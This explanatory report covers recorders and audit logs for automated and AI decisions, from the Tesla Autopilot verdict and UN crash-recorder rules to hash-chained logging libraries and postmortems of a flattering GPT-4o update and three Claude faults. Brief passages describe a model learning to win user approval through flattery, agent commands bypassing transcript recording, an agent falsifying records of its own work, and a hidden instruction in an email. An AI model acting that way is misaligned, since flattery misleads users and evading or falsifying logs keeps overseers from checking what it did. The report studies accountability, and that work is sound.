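The hacker used the recovered data to make an annotated video of what he claims Autopilot detected before the impact. PC Gamer describes the software plotting a path through the truck. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs argued at the start of the trial that the data and video showed Autopilot detecting the Tahoe and failing to warn McGee. They also argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on small rural roads, which it hadn't designed the system for. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and said it expected drivers to follow its warnings and the law. It also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

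Both sides' factual claims could be true, because software can detect a truck and fail to warn of it while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The jury therefore could not divide the blame from the recording alone, but the recording did show them what the software had registered, which speed and braking figures can't show. To determine whether pressing the accelerator caused the missing warning, someone would have to run the 2019 software on the recorded sensor data with and without the accelerator signal.

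In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable. ifeng reports that the award against the company was about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict, but the full $243 million award still stood when the case reached the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In its appeal, Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

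Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, telling the court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a similar argument and added that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would cut the $200 million punitive award to about $129 million. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side responded in September 2026. They argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety. The appeal was still pending that autumn.

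### Motion and control

The collision snapshot was a type of record specific to Tesla, and the plaintiffs needed a hacker to find it. Regulators have tried to standardise two simpler recorders.

An event data recorder (EDR) stores how a vehicle moved around the time of a crash. Under UN Regulation 160 (available on EUR-Lex), the recorder continually updates a temporary buffer and saves it when a trigger occurs, such as an airbag firing. The data include the change in the car's speed, anti-lock brake activity and the state of the airbag warning lamp, but exclude the location, date, time and information about the driver. An EDR might therefore show that a car hit a truck at 62 miles per hour without braking, but not whether a person or a computer was steering.

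A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) fills that gap by recording who or what was in control. The UN working group that designed it originally aimed to record enough to "establish the cause of any crash", according to *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a set of slides by one of the group's chairs. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the group later settled on the narrower aims of monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Courts may use the data to decide liability, but the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that this was not the main goal.

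UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in every car with an automated lane keeping system. Such a system keeps the car in its lane, and sometimes changes lanes, until it asks the driver to take over, a request the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, typically a stop.

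| Subject | Events the recorder must store |
|---|---|
| Switching on and off | Activation; deactivation by the driver's switch, by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand | The demand and its reason: planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver absent or unbuckled, system failure, braking, accelerating, or use of the direction indicator |
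| Limits on the driver | Reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Emergencies | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Failures | Severe failure of the lane keeping system or of the vehicle |
| Crashes | EDR trigger; detected collision |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abortion of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

The recorder must keep most lane-change entries only if they fall within 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision or a similar event. Each entry carries the date and a time accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version installed at the time. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. A note in the regulation suggests a capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

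Manufacturers share this schema but not code or a store, because each builds its own recorder and each car keeps its own entries. They must protect the data against manipulation, ensure that it survives a crash of a set severity, and make it readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. The lane keeping system also can't switch on unless the recorder is working, whereas Earnest could keep lending without recording overrides.

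None of this applied to McGee's car. Regulation 157 allows lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Driver assistance has a separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect five years after the crash. The United States has also not joined the agreement under which both regulations were made.

### An invented crash on a motorway

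Suppose a car with a Regulation 157 recorder is driving itself at 100 kilometres per hour and hits a van stopped in its lane. The recorder contains five entries.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Activation | |
| 09:41:30 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 09:41:36 | Start of emergency manoeuvre | |
| 09:41:38 | EDR trigger | |
| 09:41:38 | Detected collision | |

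There is no deactivation entry, so the system was in control from 09:14 until the impact. It asked the driver to take over about eight seconds before the impact, and the driver didn't. The recorded reason for the request was an unplanned event, rather than a system failure or an unavailable driver. Two seconds before the impact, the car began an emergency manoeuvre. These entries should refute any claim by the driver that the system gave no warning, or by the manufacturer that the driver had switched it off.

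The recorded data are much less helpful in explaining why the car hit the van. If the car braked at 5 metres per second squared, it covered about 46 metres in those last two seconds, so the van was about that far ahead when the braking began. (The timestamps are so coarse that the interval could also have been one second or three, and the distance 25 or 61 metres.) Braking at that rate from this speed, the car would need about 77 metres to stop. Regulation 157 requires a system approved for 100 kilometres per hour to detect what is ahead at 90 metres or more, so earlier braking could have prevented the crash.

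The sensors may have missed the van until late. Alternatively, the software may have detected it in time but taken it for something harmless, or recognised it but predicted that it would move off. All three would produce the same five entries, though an engineer would look for a different fault in each case. The "unplanned event" is also ambiguous, because the van was still more than 200 metres away at 09:41:30 and the system could have been reacting to heavy rain or missing lane markings.

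The collision snapshot in the Tesla case contained evidence about what Autopilot had detected, which the Regulation 157 list leaves out. If a Regulation 157 recorder had been the only one in McGee's car, the jury would have had firmer evidence about who was in control but probably none about whether Autopilot had detected the truck.

### The rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (ADS) on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require a richer record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes dated events much like those in Regulation 157, plus continuous measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 correction to the draft that made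 images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

In the invented crash, seven seconds of images would begin when the van was about 185 metres away. They would show the rain or the lane markings, and when the van came into view. They might not show how the software classified the van, because they are a record of what the camera captured. A replay could settle that if the manufacturer still had the same version of the software.

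The new rules also address part of the access problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so they should not need a hacker. However, the manufacturer may store the data outside the vehicle, and a crash victim who wants data from a company's servers could have to rely on the company to provide it, as the Benavides family did at first.

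OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of the carmakers and their suppliers, objected to several proposed triggers for lorries and buses. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that a sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would occur too often for a recorder to store the data over several months. There are also now two UN lists of events, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden's representative asked in January 2026 whether the older one, in Regulation 157, would be brought into line with the newer one.

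The UN voted twice on identical rules because the major car markets belong to different treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting the rules but can notify the UN in writing that it won't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. NHTSA had not yet decided how the rules might relate to American law.

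China already has a mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the country is now drafting broader national standards for automated driving, which will build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements. A shared schema can therefore still split into national versions that have the UN list in common.

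UN officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The rules don't cover assisted driving, so they still wouldn't apply to a car like McGee's.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an equivalent of the flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a device that records all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that applies its ethical rules. The paper argues that an investigator could use the sequence of those states before an accident to discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. It calls for different standards for different uses, and a single mandatory standard for driverless cars.

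That promise is plausible for a robot that reasons with explicit rules, because the recording would show which rule applied. Many current systems rely on trained networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers. A full recording of those numbers would help an investigator replay a decision, but probably not understand why the system made it.

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a draft open standard for black boxes in robots that interact with people. The black box could be a separate device or a software module, and it would securely record what the robot's sensors registered, what its motors did and what its control system decided. It is intended partly for investigating near misses, which a recorder triggered only by a collision would probably not capture.

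The researchers offered the draft to other roboticists for discussion and planned further versions, but it appears to have remained a research proposal. Carmakers had to include a recorder to get automated lane keeping approved in the countries that apply Regulation 157, but makers of social robots don't seem to have faced similar pressure.

### How far the flight recorder comparison holds

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of technical advice on the new UN recorder, also compares it to an aircraft's black box. The devices are similar in that both have to survive a crash and resist tampering, but the institutions around them are less alike. After a serious air accident, a public investigator usually takes the recorders and reads them. In the Tesla case, the manufacturer had received the upload, and the victims' lawyers had to find their own expert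 to recover the rest. An independent investigator who knew what to ask for and had the power to get it would have helped them more than a better recorder. The same question of access comes up when outsiders investigate an AI developer.

Regulators could keep the list of events that cars must record short because they had already defined what the system may do. Regulation 157 sets out when lane keeping may switch on, how a driver overrides it, when it must request that the driver take over, and how it stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. Most of the recorder's entries mark a change from one of these states to another. A collision also provides a physical signal for saving the data, and the entries take up little storage.

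General-purpose AI has no comparable set of states. An agent can use the same tool call to email an invoice or to leak a customer's file, and the two differ in the content of the message and in what the user had authorised. Often there is also no impact to trigger a recording. The Finnish loan refusal came to light only because the applicant complained.

This is probably why Ezell and colleagues' list for agents consists largely of content, such as prompts, web pages and reasoning traces. An investigator who doesn't know in advance which event will matter needs most of the text. Keeping it takes more storage and exposes more private information. A car's control entries over six months reveal roughly when someone drove on a motorway, but chatbot conversations over the same period may include details of the person's health, finances and marriage.

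Part of the car's list could still apply to AI agents. Developers could record when an agent started and stopped, which model version and permissions it had, when it asked a person for approval, who gave it, and when a safety filter blocked an action. An investigator could then establish who was in control when an agent moved money out of an account. To find out why the agent moved it, the investigator would still need the text the agent had read. Even this short list would require developers to agree on what counts as an approval, because otherwise a click that lets an agent act freely for a week would look the same in the log as a click that authorises a single payment.

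## Open-source libraries that record AI decisions

By 2026, developers could choose among several free libraries for recording model versions, evidence and approvals, many of them small and new. One of these, AuditWeave, comes with a paper that reports tests of it. Its developer, independent researcher Vimal Nakrani, released version 0.1.0 on 3 June 2026, according to the Python package index, PyPI (2026).

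### Tracing a conclusion to its evidence

AuditWeave is shared code with a small built-in schema, and each organisation that installs it keeps its own records. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) defines six types of event. The loan examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Event type | What it records | Example from a loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An original document or dataset | The application form |
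| Retrieval | The selection of material to answer a query | The lending rules that an AI assistant looked up |
| Transformation | A step that changes data | Working out debt as a share of income |
| Inference | A model producing an output | The credit score |
| Decision | A conclusion or classification | The refusal |
| Attestation | A person reviewing and signing off an earlier event | An underwriter's confirmation |

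Each event names the person, model or software component responsible and links to the earlier events it depended on. When a reviewer picks a conclusion, the software follows the links backwards and prints every event that conclusion depended on, one per line in reading order. It also reports whether the chain of hashes is intact.

PyPI's *AuditWeave* page gives an example in which somebody asks an AI system why third-quarter revenue beat the forecast. The system retrieves a contract for a $0.7 million licence, and the model generates an answer attributing the rise to this one-off sale. A reviewer who doubts the answer can trace the conclusion back through the model's output and the retrieval to the contract.

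These links show what the software passed to the model, but not necessarily what influenced its answer. The developer's code declares each link, and if the search had missed a larger contract, the trace would look just as complete. AuditWeave therefore helps document a decision, but to find out what caused it, someone would still have to remove the contract and ask the question again.

To protect confidential material, an event can store a document's hash instead of its text. The hash proves which file the system used, but only if somebody keeps the file. If a lender deletes the credit report, nobody can recover it from the hash. Web pages raise a similar problem because they change. According to the documentation of another recorder, arcaeon-ledger, on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, a mismatch between the stored hash and today's page does not prove tampering.

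Nakrani tested AuditWeave's speed, growth and tamper detection. On a single processor core, it took about 22 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add the same event to a plain list. Users would be unlikely to notice the delay, because a call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. He also ran 500 trials each of editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one, and the check detected the tampering in all 2,000.

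He didn't test whether auditors find the right answer sooner or more often with the trace than with ordinary logs. The results show that the library takes few resources to run and works as designed, but its usefulness to reviewers is still an assumption.

### The fields for one refused loan

AuditWeave defines six types of event but leaves much of their content to the developer. For example, none of the six types requires a lender to record the cut-off. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for corporate security chiefs, gives a fuller list of what to record: who acted and when, which model version and policy settings applied, the inputs and outputs, the sources the model used, and whether a person intervened. This covers most of what the record of a loan refusal needs, but leaves out the reason the lender gave the applicant.

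Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.74, above the lender's cut-off of 0.70, and an underwriter refuses her anyway. A shared schema might require these fields:

| Field | Entry for this refusal |
|---|---|
| Record number, lender, schema version | 1042; Lender A; 1.0 |
| Time of scoring | 4 March 2026, 10:15:22 UTC |
| Input snapshot | Monthly income €2,100; payment defaults 0; months in current job 7 |
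| Source of each input | Application form, except defaults: credit register, 3 March |
| Model version | 3.2, with hashes of the model file and of the code that prepares its inputs |
| Cut-off and other settings | Approve at 0.70 or above |
| Score | 0.74 |
| Recommendation | Approve |
| Human override | Underwriter 17, 10:40:05 UTC, refused; reason: irregular income |
| Final outcome | Refused |
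| Reason sent to the applicant | Credit score too low |
| Previous hash and own hash | Two values that link the entry to the chain |

An append-only log would spread these fields over several linked entries, because the underwriter acts after the model. The schema also has to define what each value means. "Payment defaults 0" must mean that the register showed no defaults, and the lender needs a different value for cases where nobody checked. Otherwise, its zeros will be as ambiguous as Rotterdam's.

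An investigator could put five questions to such a record:

| Question | Fields that answer it | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model know about her, and who supplied it? | Input snapshot; source of each input | Three facts, two from her and one from the register |
| Does the same model still give the same score? | Input snapshot; model version; settings; score | The replay should return 0.74 |
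| Did the software or a person refuse her? | Score; cut-off; recommendation; human override; final outcome | A person |
| Did the letter give the real reason? | Human override; reason sent | No, because her score was high enough |
| Whom else did this underwriter refuse against the model's recommendation? | Recommendation, human override and final outcome in every record | A list to check for a pattern |

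The lender must also keep the model and code files for the replay, because the record contains only their hashes. Answering the question about other applicants requires records that an investigator can search together. A search across several lenders works only if they all define an override the same way. Some might log an underwriter's refusal as an override, while others log it as a new decision. AuditWeave's event types would probably also represent it as a new decision.

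### What a hash chain catches

All five answers depend on nobody having changed the record since the refusal. The formula for a hash chain is short:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry i, and the chain starts from an agreed value h(0). AuditWeave uses SHA-256 for H. A toy function shows the same mechanism with numbers small enough to check by hand. In this example, H(p, r) is the last three digits of 31 × p + 17 × r, and h(0) is 0. The log's three entries are the applicant's monthly income, her score in hundredths, and a code 2 for "refused".

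| Entry | Record | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 2,100 | 31 × 0 + 17 × 2,100 = 35,700 | 700 |
| 2 | Score 74 | 31 × 700 + 17 × 74 = 22,958 | 958 |
| 3 | Refused, code 2 | 31 × 958 + 17 × 2 = 29,732 | 732 |

The applicant complains, and someone at the lender changes her score from 74 to 64 so that the refusal looks automatic. A checker recalculates the second entry as 31 × 700 + 17 × 64 = 22,788 and gets a hash of 788. The log has 958, so the check fails at that entry.

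The forger can replace 958 with 788. The second entry now passes, but the third fails, because 31 × 788 + 17 × 2 = 24,462 gives 462 and the log says 732. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well. (With the toy function, the forger could instead look for a different score that happens to give 958. Nobody is known to have managed that with SHA-256.)

Two programs must also turn the same record into exactly the same bytes before they hash it, since a different field order or an extra space changes the hash. Halo-record, a recorder for AI agents, follows a published rule for this conversion, according to PyPI's *halo-record* page.

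Changes to a schema can cause false alarms. The *waxseal* page on PyPI describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed part of each record without marking the new version. Every old record then failed the integrity check, as if someone had tampered with the whole archive. The loan record carries a schema version to prevent this. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), a format proposed in September, also requires a version in every entry.

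### What a hash chain misses

Once the forger replaces 732 with 462, all three entries pass. At the speed Nakrani measured, recalculating a chain of a million entries would take roughly half a minute. He acknowledges that AuditWeave can't detect such a forgery if the forger controls the storage, and that the remedy is to store the latest hash with an outside party.

The forger can also delete the third and last entry, which removes the refusal, and the first two will still pass. Nakrani's trials nevertheless detected every deletion, which is slightly puzzling. Either the trials never removed the last event or the software checks something besides the chain, and the paper doesn't say which.

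Some products add a secret key to the calculation. According to PyPI's *auditchain* page, a party without the key can't then silently rewrite the log. This should stop an intruder, but a lender that holds the key can still rewrite its own records. Signatures have a related weakness if the key for checking them comes from the log itself. According to the PyPI page for a recorder called Sasana, a log rewritten from scratch and signed with a new key also passes the check.

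An outside copy of the hash would have revealed the forgery in the example. If a regulator had received "three entries, latest hash 732" on the evening of the refusal, the lender's new value of 462 would have exposed the rewrite, and a count of two would have exposed the deletion. The regulator needs no personal data for these checks. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a thousand lenders each sending one a day would send about 12 megabytes a year. This shared store would hold hashes rather than records. A lender could still rewrite the day's entries before sending that evening's hash.

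A witness can't detect an event that the system never recorded. If the underwriter refuses the applicant by telephone and doesn't log it, the chain has no gap and the count is correct. A witness also can't detect an entry that was false when it was first written, since software that wrongly recorded 64 from the start would still produce a valid chain.

Records can be wrong without any dishonesty. In October 2026, developers fixed a fault in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the model inputs and outputs in Inspect's logs could change when an agent later edited a message. That month the developers also stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. An agent that falsifies records of its own work is a harder case, because investigators must then rely on records from the system they are investigating.

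### Selling the evidence to customers

Halo-record is for companies that sell AI agents and have to reassure their customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote it, previously spent several years at Vanta, a firm that helps companies pass security audits. The library records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. From these records, the vendor can give the customer a report that anyone can check without a key or an account.

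Kuan announced the project in July 2026 under the username brian_kuan, in *Show HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Two readers asked why a vendor that holds its own chain couldn't edit an entry and recalculate the rest. The toy example shows that it could. Kuan claims in the documentation that a chain held by the vendor proves that nobody edited it, but then concedes that the vendor could delete a bad day's entries and re-seal the chain. The vendor could edit an entry in the same way. One of the readers added that a vendor could keep a flawless log while copying the customer's data with code that bypasses the log.

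Kuan's answer is a witness outside the vendor's control that stores a count and the latest hash at intervals. He replied in the thread that a missed deposit would be visible. He calls the result proof of completeness, which is too strong because the witness covers only entries that reached the log. Another reader objected that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. Kuan agreed and asked whether an audit firm or a standards body should do it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that he plans to fund the project with his own hosted witness service.

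Halo-record stores hashes and a summary of an agent's inputs instead of the raw inputs, after a filter has removed text that looks like passwords or personal data. This protects customers and makes the log easier to share, but it limits what an investigator can find out. An investigator who suspects that the agent received a particular email can hash that email and compare the result with the log. Without a specific input to check, the investigator has only the summary, which may omit a hidden instruction.

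### Records for engineers and testers

Engineers already collect large amounts of data about running software, mostly to find out why it is slow or broken. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a shared schema for such data so that tools from different companies can read it, without requiring the data to be kept in a shared store. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for one call to a model, and a companion page covers agents. Both were marked "Development" in spring 2026, meaning that names and structure can still change.

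OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed over time, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in each of five successive versions. Version 1.37 renamed the field for a model's supplier from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added a record for retrieval, which is one of AuditWeave's six basic types. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells developers whose tools use version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer versions by default, so that existing dashboards keep working. An investigator with logs from two companies may therefore have to search for both field names to avoid missing one company's records.

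OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page now points to a separate repository for its GenAI conventions. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions moved there in June 2026, and the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

Inspect's logs hold more content, because testers need to know exactly what a model did. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a file for each test run that records the task, the model, the settings, token counts, errors, and the input, output and score of every test item. One command exports the settings from a log, and another repeats the run with them. This is the closest any of these tools comes to built-in replay, though a model behind a company's interface may have changed since the original run.

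Users can correct a score, and the log keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. Nothing in the documentation suggests a hash chain, so someone could change the file directly without leaving a trace. That seems acceptable for researchers correcting honest mistakes, but it would be a weakness in a dispute between a lender and an applicant.

Investigators should also be careful with logs from other people, because retrying a run executes code that the log names. UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust, which would exclude a log supplied by a suspect.

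### FAT Forensics tests models

*FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) presented a toolbox for testing the fairness, accountability and transparency of data, models and individual predictions. Despite its name, the toolbox doesn't record decisions. It can count the training examples from each group, compare a model's error rates between groups, or search for a change to one person's data that would reverse a prediction. Limiting that search to protected characteristics such as gender tests for discrimination against that person.

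One of its functions estimates how common a combination of values was in the training data. A counterfactual search can use this estimate to skip impossible people, such as a 200-year-old.

FAT Forensics complements libraries that record decisions. An investigator could use the toolbox to find out what would have lowered the score in the lender example, but only if the lender had kept the input snapshot and the model file.

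Sokol and colleagues warned that researchers often abandon software once the accompanying paper is out, a problem they called "paperware". Development of their own toolbox, FAT Forensics, has slowed but not stopped. In May 2026, ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of FAT Forensics* listed the latest version, 0.1.2, as more than three years old, but a summary page on the same site shows a change to the code in April 2026.

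| Project | Maintainer | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Vimal Nakrani | Version 0.1.0, released in June |
| Halo-record | Brian Kuan | Early adopters, mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out |
| FAT Forensics | Researchers from the University of Bristol | No new version for over three years; occasional changes to the code |
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | OpenTelemetry project | In development; no official release by late August |
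| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Version 0.3.287 on 31 October; new versions every few days |

A bank that must keep loan records for years would take a risk by relying on the recorders in this table, because two of them depend on one person each and Inspect, though well maintained, changes constantly. The bank could reduce the risk by storing its records in a documented, plain text format that stays readable after the software is gone. AuditWeave and Halo-record both write one line of text per event.

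### What machine-learning projects log

In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied what developers do in practice. They picked 20 open-source Python libraries for privacy, fairness, explanation or security, and searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that use them. After discarding toy projects such as student assignments, they had 85 projects left.

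The study found 5,733 calls to the libraries' functions in these projects, of which 5,120 (89.3 percent) were for privacy and 118 (2.1 percent) for fairness. Of 382 issue discussions sampled at random from 44,877 in a wider set of machine-learning projects, only 31 concerned any of these principles, and about ten of those were about transparency and explanation.

Foalem and colleagues found that developers didn't regularly log differences in treatment between groups, the parameters that describe how well a training method protects personal data, or SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Developers do log technical performance. One project in the study, for example, records its model's prediction error during training and validation.

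The sample probably makes the profession look better than it is, because all 85 projects had at least imported a relevant library. A privacy library may need many calls to do one job, so the 89.3 percent figure for function calls doesn't mean that developers care forty times as much about privacy as about fairness. Open-source projects also may not resemble the systems inside a bank. The survey about the logging scheme the researchers proposed went to 2,735 contributors, but only 22 replied, more than half of them researchers, which is too few to show that practitioners support the scheme.

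Logging all of these measurements wouldn't be enough to answer the five questions about the refused applicant, because fairness figures describe how a model treats groups rather than what happened to her. An investigator who has the inputs, outputs and model can usually calculate fairness figures and SHAP values later, but can't recover her inputs from a fairness figure. A lender with limited storage therefore seems better off keeping the inputs first. Privacy parameters are an exception because they depend on how the model was trained and have to be recorded during training.

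### Why formats multiply

New formats kept appearing in 2026. The *GuardClaw* page on PyPI describes a "vendor-neutral" specification for tool calls. Several people have also submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft doesn't imply IETF support.

People need different things from these records. An engineer fixing a slow chatbot needs timings and costs for thousands of calls. An auditor needs one conclusion and everything it was based on, and a court needs to know who could have altered the file. The drafts reflect these differences. Clifford's format records what a system believed, on what evidence, and who authorised its actions. Another IETF draft starts each record with a signed statement of what the AI system was allowed to do, so that a reader can compare it with what the system did. IETF's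 *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026) lets an organisation encrypt an entry's content and later destroy the key while the chain still passes the check, which would suit a company that has to delete personal data.

Optional fields let two organisations claim to use the same format but produce records that can't be compared. The most important example is the content of prompts and answers. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, points out that an engineer usually has to read both to understand a bad response, but that telemetry conventions leave out such sensitive data by default. A company that accepts the default will have a valid record of when its assistant answered and how long it took, but not of what it said.

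Storage is another reason to leave content out. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each of 100 steps adds one message, a log that keeps every request in full will hold 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, although only 100 are different. At 1,000 steps, it will hold about half a million. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file, which made typical agent logs about ten times smaller. By default, it also keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for failed calls and the first few calls to each model. For other calls, it usually keeps a request ID that a tester can use to ask the provider about the call, though the provider may no longer have the data, depending on its retention period.

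Converters can make it easier to work with many formats. Halo-record can import OpenTelemetry records, and Transluce's *Inspect* page documents a tool that converts Inspect logs into the format used by Docent, a separate program. A converter can rename fields or rearrange a file, but it can't supply a cut-off or prompt that is missing from the original log.

### One core or a format for each sector

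Records of a loan refusal, a medical recommendation and an agent's bank transfer all need a time, a system version, a responsible person or program, links to earlier events and, ideally, a hash. If these fields had a common format, a company that sells the same assistant to banks and hospitals would need only one recorder, and investigators could check every log with the same program. IETF's *evidence.\* family* (2026) takes this approach, with a common vocabulary and hashing rules that separate record types build on. International standards bodies have also been working on a general standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

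The argument for separate formats is that a core everyone can accept may contain too little to be useful. From the core fields alone, an investigator could learn when the lender refused the applicant, which model version was running and perhaps that an underwriter was involved. The model's inputs, the score, the cut-off and the letter would all be in the lending extension. Separate formats also let specialists agree on precise terms. The UN's list for lane-keeping cars would have been much harder to write if banks and hospitals had also taken part, and they could have used almost none of it.

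Separate log formats become a problem when one system works across sectors. Suppose an AI agent at a clinic books an operation and arranges a loan to pay for it. If the medical and financial logs share no identifiers, investigators would have to match their entries by timestamp and might not be able to tell whether the booking led to the loan or the other way round.

A common core with sector extensions therefore looks like the better choice, as long as the extensions are compulsory. Hashing, version numbers and links between events depend little on whether the system lends money or drives a car, so there is little to gain from defining them separately for each sector. The fields that explain a decision depend on the sector, and banking supervisors are better placed than software developers to define what counts as an override. If the supervisors left the lending fields optional, a lender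 could follow the core fully and still have no record of why it turned anyone down.

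## Replaying and explaining a hosted chatbot that has changed

Even a complete log of a chatbot's answer is hard to test if the chatbot runs on the provider's computers. The provider can change the model, its system prompt or the server software at any time, and the version that gave the answer may be gone by the time somebody complains. OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated their own chatbots in 2025 and published their findings. Both had white-box access, so an outside investigator would probably have learned less.

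### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

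Someone who saved a troubling answer that week would need to know almost to the hour when they received it.

| Date in 2025 | What a ChatGPT user would have reached |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version |
| 24–25 April | Either version, as the update spread |
| 26–27 April | New version, original system prompt |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | New version, changed system prompt |
| 28–29 April | Either version, during the rollback |
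| After the rollback | Earlier version |

The model's name would not identify the version, because OpenAI had made five major updates since May 2024 and called every version GPT-4o. The company admits that it did not proactively announce this update and that its release notes had too little detail about the changes.

OpenAI's account draws on the training setup, pre-launch test results, testers' comments, and feedback after launch. The new version did well on the standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, and OpenAI launched it.

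The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had introduced the same kind of rating as a training signal, so the model had probably learned to win the approval that those ratings measure.

To train such a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the new signal from user ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a post a few days earlier, OpenAI had said only that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison quoted that line on his blog and called the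 post "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025).

There is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, because the flattery began with it and answers became more balanced when OpenAI restored the old version. The explanation of which part of the update was responsible is a hypothesis, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

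### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes changes in Claude's responses to three overlapping faults in the servers and software that ran the models.

| Fault | When | Models | How sure Anthropic was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September and fully rolled out by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Sure enough to state the share of requests that went astray |
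| A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and broken code | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Found the setting and reversed it |
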